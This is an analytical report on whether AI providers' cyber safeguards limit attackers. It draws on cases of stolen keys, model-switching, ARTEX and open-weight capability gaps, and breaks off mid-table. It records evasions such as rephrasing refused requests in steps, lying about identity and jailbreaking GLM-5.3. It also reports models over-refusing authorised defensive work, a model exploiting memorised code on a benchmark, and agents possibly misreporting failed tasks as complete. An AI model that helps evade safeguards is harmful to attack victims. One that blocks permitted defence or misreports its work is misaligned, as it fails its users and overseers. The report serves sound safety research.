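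Anthropic says a thief can sell stolen keys, use them for free computing, and make the activity look like the legitimate owner's. This disguise especially weakens monitoring. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys so that its requests blended into the owners' ordinary traffic. When a provider notices, it has to cut off a key that a legitimate business depends on, and the thief can switch to another.

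Brokers also sell stolen access to resellers, who offer it at a discount. Security Affairs' *Google*, a news article on Google's February findings, reports that criminals buy stolen keys to other companies' models on a black market too. The article describes Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private AI for criminals but which ran on a mixture of commercial and open-source tools.

Some resellers cheat their customers. One group offered cheap Claude access, but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic passwords. Criminals who buy access from resellers therefore face some of the risks of any black market, which raises their costs a little.

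Bans probably create some of the demand for stolen access by making ordinary accounts riskier for criminals to use. But this trade doesn't prove that bans work, because free computing and a false identity would appeal to criminals even if no provider banned anyone.

Resold access differs from an open-weight model because requests made with a stolen key still pass through the provider's refusals, classifiers and monitoring.

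### Signs that blocks slowed or diverted attackers

The clearest case of an attacker giving up on a model involves a North Korean group that tricks software developers with fake job offers. In October 2024, the group opened four Claude accounts. Automated checks banned two before anyone had sent a prompt, apparently because the group was using internet addresses already linked to North Korea. Anthropic reported that the group then abandoned the other two.

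The ban completely ended the group's use of Claude. Its wider campaign still went on to produce new malware and compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside researchers cited by Anthropic. The campaign might have compromised more victims with Claude's help, but losing access to one model did not stop it.

There is some evidence that refusals change how attackers work. After the model blocked their direct requests, the Russian-speaking users whom OpenAI banned began asking for coding help in steps, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This presumably slowed them down, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. The same pattern appeared outside hacking when Claude refused to help a Russian propaganda operation accuse named people of being militants, and the operator switched to attributing claims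 to anonymous sources.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may also use different models at different points in an operation. Someone who already uses two models can easily move a refused task from one to the other. The use of several models does not prove that refusals caused the switching, since people also choose models for price and quality.

Better safeguards may have kept attackers away from Anthropic's strongest models. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and noted that both have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The Russian-speaking group that stole keys from an AI company also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, including attacking about 30 AI companies in four days, but all of them failed.

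This is the best evidence in the disclosures that strict safeguards work, but it has other possible explanations. Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before a wider release in early June 2026, so attackers could have had general access to a model of that class only in the last part of the period. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed. Every cyber case in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which are less capable Claude models, so attackers blocked on Fable could have switched to one of those. The safeguards would then have limited how much help attackers got without stopping them, and would have prevented only the additional harm attackers could have done with Fable rather than Opus.

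### The official warnings of autumn 2026

Government agencies reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in the second half of the year. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a notice about what it calls "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct a language model through the stages of an attack. Security testers built them for authorised work, and attackers have adopted them. The notice describes attackers using cheap open models or illegally resold access. According to Martin, the agency found that the frameworks search exhaustively but are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen.

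The notice is consistent with British officials' statement three weeks earlier that exploitation had not yet risen along with the discovery of flaws. The attacks described in the notice used familiar weaknesses, so they could increase without any rise in the exploitation of newly found flaws.

The most prominent of these frameworks is ARTEX, which is free and open source. According to a November FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers have used it since at least August 2026. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. ARTEX's developer took the code down in October, but copies and a paid version continued to circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed control panels.

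The FBI issued another warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The warning describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the affected agencies or the attackers. Skinner adds that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says it has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

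Critics of strict safeguards can fairly cite these warnings as evidence that attackers have alternatives. AI-assisted attacks rose while the leading providers were using classifiers, refusals and bans, and the British notice describes two ways attackers can avoid using an ordinary customer account.

But the notice mentions open models and resold access together and does not specify how much each contributes. If most attackers used resold access to hosted models, providers would still receive their requests, and stricter classifiers might stop some of them. Stricter classifiers would make little difference to these attacks if most attackers used open models, and would make more work for defenders. The FBI's technical details cover network addresses and login attempts, which help a company recognise an intruder but do not identify the model used.

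The warnings also cannot show what would have happened without safeguards. Reported attacks may have increased because models improved, because ARTEX became available, or because agencies became better at recognising AI in an attack. Any of these could produce a rise even while safeguards were preventing many attacks. A fall would not have proved that the safeguards worked, either.

### Refusal compared with monitoring and bans

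The cases that Anthropic disclosed in August and November 2025 suggest that it caught attackers mainly through monitoring and account checks. How early it caught them varied greatly from case to case.

| Operation | What had happened before Anthropic found it | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | At least 17 organisations possibly affected in a month | Investigators went looking for abuse |
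| GTG-1002 espionage | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins | Sustained activity triggered detection |
| Chinese campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure | Nine months of use, with telecoms companies and government databases apparently compromised | Investigators went looking for abuse |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Malware samples on a public scanning site within two hours of Claude writing the code | Automated analysis of usage |
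| North Korean fake job offers | No prompts sent | Automated checks on new accounts |

The GTG-1002 case shows the advantage of looking at many requests together. The attackers ran several operations a second for days against dozens of organisations, which is hard to mistake for an engineer checking an invoice page. Monitoring also interferes less with defenders than refusals do, because they can keep working while the provider examines the account. If most of the protection came from monitoring, providers could loosen their refusals and lose little protection.

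The malware developer's case shows the limits of that argument. Someone may have been using the code within two hours, and a ban the next day would not have taken it back. Monitoring suits long campaigns, in which an early ban prevents the later stages. When a single answer does most of the harm, safeguards have to block the request before the model answers it.

Providers can also ban legitimate users by mistake. A penetration tester who works quickly against many machines may look like an intruder, and losing an account harms the tester more than having one request refused. Stolen keys make this more likely, because the suspicious activity appears under an innocent customer's name.

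The layers also depend on each other. Anthropic used what it learned from both 2025 campaigns to improve its classifiers. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, it had started blocking prohibited activity, such as ransomware development and mass data theft, in real time on its most capable models. It had also begun sending riskier dual-use work through its verification programme. The 2025 campaigns are therefore a poor test of today's safeguards, and mainly show that trained refusals were not enough.

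Published cases can't show how many attackers refusals stop, because an attacker who meets a refusal and gives up never becomes a case study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people try to misuse a model, refusals turn away 9,000, and investigators catch 800 of the rest. Now suppose that only 1,000 people try, refusals turn away none of them, and investigators again catch 800. In both cases the provider announces 800 bans, all of them for attackers who got past the refusals, even though refusals stopped 90% of attackers in the first case and none in the second.

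The disclosures leave out the attackers whom safeguards stopped most easily and also those whom nobody detected, who may be the most capable. A group that worked slowly and spread its requests across many stolen keys would be less likely to appear in a report than GTG-1002, which sent thousands of requests at its peak.

Developers also choose what to publish about themselves. A company gains from showing that it catches attackers, and may gain from showing that its models are powerful. Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by arguing that the abilities the attackers misused also make Claude crucial for defence. Outsiders can check some of the facts. Microsoft had separately reported the attacks on hotel networks that Anthropic attributes to the attackers in its Russian espionage case. Outsiders are much less able to check how the safeguards performed, because only the provider has the conversations.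 The prompts and ransom notes printed in Anthropic's August 2025 report are simulations.

### The missing comparison

To learn how much safeguards reduce harm, researchers would need to compare attackers who have a safeguarded model with similar attackers who have the same model without safeguards. Neither Anthropic's case studies nor the analysis by Guru and colleagues makes this comparison. In its 2026 cases, Anthropic does try to estimate uplift, meaning how much AI added to an attacker's speed, scale and depth, but this compares an attack using a safeguarded model with an imagined attack without AI.

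A controlled study could recruit people of similar skill and randomly assign them to four groups, all attacking a practice network. The first group would have no AI, the second a model with its normal safeguards, and the third the same model without them. The fourth would have the safeguarded model and permission to use any open-weight model. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much the safeguards hinder an attacker who has no substitute. The difference between the third and fourth would show how much of that protection remains once attackers can switch. If researchers gave defensive tasks to a second set of volunteers under the same conditions, they could measure the burden on defenders in the same units, such as hours lost or tasks unfinished.

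Such a study would probably miss much of what monitoring and bans achieve, because a few days on a practice network do not resemble a month-long campaign. Providers could fill part of that gap by publishing, from their own records, how many accounts stop asking after a first block, how many rephrase and succeed, how long banned users remain active before anyone notices them, and how many return under another name. Until they do, the best evidence about attackers who were deterred is the forum complaints about short-lived jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues collected.

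## Open-weight models as a substitute for attackers

If an attacker whom Claude refuses can download another model that does the same work, the refusal prevents little harm, while a defender who sends the same request still loses time. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, builds a case against strict safeguards on four premises:

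1. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best hosted ones.
2. Attackers can remove an open model's safety training and train it further for attacks, which can make it more useful to them than a hosted model.
3. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, because dedicated teams watch for them there and block them.
4. Defenders may gain more than attackers from wide access. They are far more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation without AI.

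Saxe concludes that developers should make their best cyber abilities widely available on hosted models and rely on monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response to deal with misuse. This proposal would keep the safeguards that act on accounts and drop most of those that block requests. Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open models, because he considers dependence on Chinese ones a greater danger than the help that stronger American models would give attackers.

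Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies and regulators, similarly argues in an article for CEPA, a think tank, that restrictions at best delay determined attackers and at worst put defenders at a disadvantage. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, argues that until a few months ago defenders could reasonably tolerate some refusals because hosted models were so much better than open ones at reasoning and writing code. It says open models have now closed most of that gap, so defenders gain less from tolerating refusals.

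### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026, two government bodies that test AI models, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot later released the model's weights, TechInformed reported. The two bodies reported their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

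ExploitBench measures how powerful an exploit a model can build for each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

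The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models finished it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

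The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure those models' full capabilities. The difference between their scores and Kimi K3's is therefore a rough measure of the extra capability that safeguards can keep from an attacker who already has Kimi K3.

UK AISI and CAISI do not express the difference in months, but Kimi K3 was at least three months behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview on this kind of work. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a restricted model, in April 2026 and reported that it reached the most serious outcome for 21 of the 41 flaws. Three months later, Kimi K3 could not do this for any of them.

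Other evaluators have estimated the gap by finding which older hosted model an open model matches. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several benchmarks. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. For that model, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports an estimate from CAISI's parent agency, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

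| Open model | Evaluator | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Internal evaluations | 6 to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | Short tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined cyber benchmarks | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI's parent agency, reported by AsiaOne | Cyber evaluation | About 4 |
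| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 |

Saxe's first premise is therefore right that open-weight models trail commercial ones by a few months, but models a few months apart can differ greatly in ability when progress is fast. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic work (long tasks done without supervision). When CAISI ran ExploitBench a few weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

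The gap also depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Mythos. Irregular ran 13 longer scenarios, in which a model had to choose a route through a network and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different assessment. An attacker who needs one exploit may lose little by switching to GLM-5.3, but one who wants a model to run a whole break-in probably loses a lot.

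Some of these scores may be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. A model can't rely on memory in the same way when it attacks a company's private software. Irregular has seen hosted models use memorised code too, so the problem makes all such scores less reliable without clearly widening or narrowing the gap between open-weight and hosted models.

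A gap in months can also understate how useful a cheaper model is. The security testing company XBOW found that mid-priced models, including GLM-5.2, can now handle moderately complex jobs that such models failed at six months earlier. Its head of AI, Albert Ziegler, told CyberScoop (*AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, 2026) that these models sometimes overtake the best ones because users can afford to run them for longer. Kimi K3, for example, succeeded in one attempt out of ten. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, close to what the best hosted model achieves in a single attempt.

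But repeated attempts don't help with tasks a model can't do at all, which for Kimi K3 may include the most serious kind of browser exploit. Against a real network, each failed break-in also gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

### Removing the safeguards and running the model

The first half of Saxe's second premise has strong evidence. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers added a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose. Most attackers would therefore not need to remove the model's safeguards. Those who did could retrain it on their own machines to remove them, and CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people can misuse the model.

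Z.ai added more protection to GLM-5.3. According to journalists Baptista and Chen, the company screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trains it to reject malicious tasks. People who run the model themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the trained refusals remain. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple methods to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's results agree with theirs, as GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios.

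Saxe gives no evidence for the other half of the premise, that extra training can make an open model more useful to attackers than a hosted one. UK AISI says only that it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

Running such a model is harder than downloading it. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have about 700 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that uses one byte for each parameter, so the parameters alone take up about 700 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Saxe estimates that eight H200s, Nvidia chips made for data centres, are enough, and expects smaller versions to need less. Cisco Talos warns security teams that want to host their own model that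 the chips can take months to arrive and most teams lack the specialists to run them.

Paying for access avoids these problems, and the prices are low. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised rates, one long attempt on its simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But whoever sells the access, whether the developer or a cloud company that hosts open models, can again see the customer's requests and close the account.

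Attackers without their own hardware can get both low cost and privacy only from a host who doesn't care what they do. Saxe expects a black market in access to open models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords. Such a market would matter most for novices. The forum users Hughes and colleagues studied found self-run models slow and much less useful, though most of those posts predate GLM-5.2. Organised criminals and state groups can already buy or rent the chips and hire people to run them, so they can switch first. They also do the most damage, as in the earlier example of three attacker types.

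### Whether attackers avoid services that watch them

Saxe explained the third premise in an earlier post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written about a week after the release of GLM-5.2. Saxe argues that until that release, attackers on hosted models ran a risk even if they kept finding new accounts and talked the model into helping. The provider logged everything they did, and anyone who examined the log later would learn their methods and targets. Saxe thinks this kept many attackers from using AI agents seriously.

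Many attackers accepted the risk anyway, including the group behind GTG-1002 and the users of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. Others use open models, as the British notice of November reported. Cisco Talos says that state-backed groups switched to running models on their own machines after providers banned them, but it names no source.

The premise also supports Saxe's conclusion less than it seems to. If attackers stay away from hosted models because providers monitor and block them, those safeguards are working. An attacker driven from GPT-6 Astra to GLM-5.3 has a weaker tool, at least for long operations. Saxe's proposal would keep the monitoring but remove much of the blocking, and nobody has measured how many attackers would return if only the monitoring remained.

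### Whether defenders gain most

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Saxe adds that defenders have fixed flaws found by the strongest models much faster than attackers have exploited new ones. In November, British officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation.

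These results show that defenders benefit from access, but not that they would benefit as much if attackers had the same access. The Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview while Anthropic kept it from the public, so supporters of safeguards can cite the same 10,000 vulnerabilities as evidence that a head start works. Separating the two explanations would require a similar model that was available to everyone from the first day.

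Saxe's list of what defenders should fix includes administration pages exposed to the internet, accounts with no second login step, and old software with known flaws. Organisations can repair most of these, and attackers can exploit them, without the most capable model available. Safeguards on the strongest models therefore do little to protect poorly defended organisations or to hinder their repairs. The dispute is mainly about hard targets such as browsers and operating systems, where finding and exploiting a new flaw takes exceptional skill and where Kimi K3 was furthest behind.

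Small security teams and open-source developers have a stronger complaint, because a programme for selected partners can easily miss them. They protect software that many others depend on. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, which profits from this view, argues that advanced defensive tools should be open to these groups, not controlled by a few companies. Some defenders can use open models themselves. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after hosted models refused to help.

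Cisco Talos sees defenders at an unfair disadvantage because attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse, while most defenders lack the chips and staff to run one. But many attackers lack these resources too. The disadvantage is greatest for small companies facing well-funded attackers. Small companies also have the most trouble proving to a provider that they deserve looser safeguards.

### What the remaining months are worth

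The main reply to Saxe is that open models will catch up, but until they do, a safeguard on the strongest hosted model keeps attackers from something they can't get elsewhere. Defenders can use that time to find and patch flaws. UK AISI calls this "preparation time". It lasts roughly as long as the gap in the table above, counted from the hosted model's release.

An example with invented numbers shows how the benefit shrinks as the gap narrows. A new hosted model can find and exploit 1,000 flaws that no earlier model could. Defenders use it to patch 25% of the remaining flaws each month, so 750 remain after one month and about 563 after two. Each flaw left unpatched for a month while attackers can exploit it counts as one flaw-month of exposure. If attackers could use the model freely from the first day, the total exposure would be 1,000 + 750 + 563 and so on, or 4,000 flaw-months.

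If safeguards keep attackers from using the model until an open model matches it, they prevent all the exposure before then. The last column shows the result if the provider never loosens the safeguards and they also block so much defensive work that defenders patch only 15% of the remaining flaws each month.

| Gap | Flaws left when attackers catch up, at 25% a month | Flaw-months avoided, patching at 25% | Flaw-months avoided, patching at 15% |
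|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 56 | 3,775 | 2,688 |
| 7 months | 133 | 3,466 | 1,863 |
| 4 months | 316 | 2,734 | 520 |
| 2 months | 563 | 1,750 | −817 |
| 1 month | 750 | 1,000 | −1,667 |

If the safeguards don't slow defenders, even a one-month gap between commercial and open-weight models helps. Narrowing the gap from ten months to seven reduces the benefit only slightly, because defenders patch most of the flaws within seven months. Narrowing it from four months to two removes more than a third of the benefit.

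If the safeguards do slow defenders, they do more harm than good once the gap falls below about three months. Most of the harm comes from keeping them unchanged after attackers have caught up. With a two-month gap, keeping the blocks causes a loss of 817 flaw-months. If the provider instead removed them as soon as an open model matched its own, patching would return to 25% and the result would be a gain of 1,110 flaw-months. A provider following this rule would test new open models as they appear and stop blocking whatever those models can do equally well. Anthropic partly follows it by being less strict about vulnerability searches that other models can manage.

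The example assumes that every attacker switches on the day an open model catches up. In practice, the cost and difficulty of running one would spread the switch over a longer period, which makes the safeguards more useful than they are in the example. But the example also assumes that no attacker gets past the safeguards before that day, which overstates their usefulness.

Both the gap and the patching rate can change. UK AISI estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It warned that these estimates could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the large jumps in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues now put GLM-5.3, released about four months after Mythos Preview, among the models with similar abilities. On that evidence, the April jump did not lengthen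 the gap for exploit building.

A US chip rule of November 2026 may lengthen the time open models take to match hosted ones. Chinese companies make the leading open models, and if the rule leaves them with less computing power, they will probably release new ones more slowly. Defenders would then have more time to prepare after each new hosted model comes out. The rule doesn't affect copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

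## A defence competition that measured refusals of defenders

The harm safeguards do to defenders depends first on how often they stop legitimate work. Campbell and colleagues tried to measure this in March 2026. Most of them were at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. The study used requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams keep live computer systems running while professional testers attack them. The organisers had authorised everything the students did, so the study treats every refusal as a false positive.

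### What the models refused

The data consist of 2,390 exchanges, each a single prompt and answer with no earlier conversation. The answers came from three 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. A program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm unable to". Campbell and colleagues counted flat refusals, deflections and vague advice as refusals.

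By this count the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates varied much more with the content of the request:

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With both attack vocabulary and a claim | 50.0% |
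| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

"Attack vocabulary" means any of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". A claim of authorisation could be the word "authorized", the competition's name, or "blue team", the usual term for defenders.

The figure for system hardening is the most surprising. Hardening means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack, which seldom helps an intruder. Linder and colleagues, for example, rate a request to tighten a company's access permissions as posing negligible or no risk.

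Campbell (2026) adds in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale AI's website, that models seemed somewhat more likely to help when a student described damage already under way. The advantage disappeared if the request also contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation. Campbell gives no figures for this.

### Why they refused

Attack vocabulary nearly tripled the refusal rate, but few requests contained it. The published percentages imply that about 120 of the 2,390 requests used at least one of the eleven words, and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals must have had a different cause.

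Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict from a prompt whether a model would refuse it. They scored each program by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen refused prompt as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A program that received only the attack words and authorisation claims scored 0.572, barely better than guessing. One that received an embedding of each prompt, a list of numbers representing its meaning, scored 0.827.

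Refused prompts were also similar in meaning to each other. Of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused one, 32.7% on average had also been refused, compared with 12.3% of those closest to an answered one. Campbell and colleagues conclude that training has taught the models to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, not simply to react to forbidden words. In their view, much defensive work resembles harmful requests in this way.

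That is plausible, but the comparison between 0.827 and 0.572 overstates the evidence. The eleven words appear in only 5% of prompts, so they cannot help a program sort the other 95%, however strongly models react to them. An embedding also captures vocabulary, including attack-related words other than those eleven. The test therefore rules out the eleven words as the main cause of refusals, but it does not separate the effect of meaning from that of wording in general.

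In the third test, the researchers had a language model remove claims of authorisation from the prompts while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, close to the 11.6% for prompts that never contained such a claim. This suggests that the claims themselves caused some refusals.

This experiment, the study's only one, is small. The percentages imply that between 100 and 150 prompts contained a claim, so refusals fell by about ten. Models can answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt, and the researchers describe no control in which they resubmitted the prompts unchanged, so chance may account for part of the fall. In the one example they print, the rewriting also slightly changed the stated purpose.

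The 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim is even weaker evidence. Judging from the percentages, the models seem to have refused five of ten such prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

### Whether to believe a claim of authorisation

Campbell and colleagues call the effect of these claims a paradox and offer two explanations. Justifying a request may draw attention to how sensitive it is. Attackers also often pretend to be authorised, so models may have learned to associate such language with jailbreaks.

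If the second explanation is right, the models have learned something true, because anyone can type "I am authorised" and attackers have more reason than most users to do so. The operators of GTG-1002 deceived Claude about who they were, and the extortionist of 2025 misrepresented the purpose of the work. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* describes the opposite failure, in which older models did security work on real websites and often gave the prompt's claim of authorisation as their reason.

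How much a claim should raise a provider's suspicion depends on how often honest and malicious users make one. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and that 5% of honest requests and 20% of malicious ones include a claim. These numbers are invented, although the 5% is close to the share in the competition. A request with a claim then has a 0.4% chance of being malicious, which is four times the average, but 249 of every 250 such requests are still honest.

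A provider can therefore easily justify ignoring claims of authorisation, as Linder and colleagues recommend, but would find it harder to justify refusing more often when users make them. A fourfold increase in a small risk might matter for a request that could do enormous damage, but would hardly matter for one about firewall settings. A provider that wants authorisation to count in the user's favour has to check it outside the conversation, as verified access schemes try to do.

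The problem could be worse for AI agents that do defensive work. Their standing instructions often describe their role and authority, and such statements might make some models refuse more often. A student can reword a refused question, but an agent may fail. Campbell and colleagues, who did not test any agents, warn that the agent might even report the task as complete.

### How far the results can be trusted

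The method of detecting refusals probably affected the results, especially for malware. The program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a fixed list, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about a suspicious file could easily contain either phrase, so some of the 34.3% of malware analysis answers counted as refusals may have been good answers.

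Three of the researchers checked the program by labelling 200 answers themselves. They labelled 35% as refusals, while the program labelled 50%, and their labels matched the program's on 80% of the answers. The paper concludes that its refusal rates are upper bounds.

That does not follow. The figures imply that the program wrongly flagged 35 of the 200 answers and missed five real refusals. The sample can't be typical of the whole set, since the program flagged half of it but only 12.2% of all answers. If the researchers drew equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, the same error rates across all 2,390 answers would mean about 100 false alarms and 105 missed refusals. The overall refusal rate would stay near 12%, but about a third of the recorded refusals would not be refusals, and the rates for particular tasks could be too high or too low.

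The two published accounts also differ on what the 12.2% includes. In the paper, it covers vague advice as well as plain refusals. Campbell describes it as "outright refusal" and says that adding vague answers would raise it. This matters because a defender who gets vague advice has lost less than one who gets nothing.

Most of the comparisons are correlations. The requests with and without attack vocabulary were different requests that students happened to make, although the researchers call them "semantically equivalent". Someone who writes "exploit" is probably asking for something different from someone who doesn't, and that difference may explain the refusal. The researchers say they also reworded prompts to test the effect of attack vocabulary, but they report rewording results only for claims of authorisation.

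Honest users can also ask for things that a careful provider would withhold. One student, who wanted to train future competitors, asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused to write it, and the same program would be useful to a thief. The study still counts the refusal as a false positive, and it is one by the definition used for the safeguards' burden on defenders.

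The study also doesn't show how much the refusals hurt the teams. Campbell and colleagues write that they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have been the best available evidence of harm. They don't report the outcome in either the results or the appendices.

The data contain no malicious requests, so the study cannot measure the benefit of safeguards. A model that answered everyone, including criminals, would have a perfect score. Llama's 6.6% refusal rate may show better judgement than Claude's 19.5%, or only less caution. The study estimates only one term in the formula for net benefit, the share of legitimate requests blocked, and only for three models from 2024. It cannot establish its broader conclusion that safeguards may weaken security overall.

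### Measuring both kinds of error

Researchers at Meta had already tried to measure the two errors together in *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). They defined the false refusal rate as the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. They wrote borderline prompts that sounded malicious but were harmless, and compared the results with those for requests to help with attacks.

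Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline prompts. CodeLlama-70B, a model for writing code, refused 70%, but it was only about as good as other leading models at refusing real attack requests. Its extra refusals added little or no protection, which a test with only one kind of prompt could not have shown. Average compliance with the attack requests fell from 52% in the first version of the test to 28%, though the models tested also changed.

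Later test sets adopted the idea of a trade-off between safety and usefulness, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious coding prompts. The review excludes false refusals.

The best recent measurement is *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026), which tested ten current models on 430 pieces of vulnerable software. For each piece, the model had to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working exploit. Each step was a separate task with a fresh start, making 1,290 tasks in total.

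The researchers count all analysis as safe and all exploit writing as risky. Proofs of concept fall in between, so three security experts rated each from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to doing damage. A proof of concept rated 1 might only crash a program, while one rated 4 already does harm or would need only trivial changes to do so. For their main results, the researchers treat ratings 1 and 2 as safe, which gives 587 safe tasks and 703 risky ones.

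An experiment supports that dividing line. The researchers gave two open-weight models a working proof of concept and asked for an exploit. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with proofs rated 4, compared with 15 without the proofs. Neither model succeeded on any of the nine tasks with proofs rated 1. Refusing to write the lowest-rated proofs therefore seems to withhold little from an attacker, although defenders use them to confirm that a flaw is real.

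Five of the seven hosted models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, whatever its rating. Saebo and colleagues combine the two kinds of error into one score by adding the share of safe tasks a model accepts to the share of risky tasks it refuses, then subtracting 1. A model that judges every task correctly scores 1, and one that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.

| Model or rule | Safe tasks accepted | Risky tasks refused | Score |
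|---|---|---|---|
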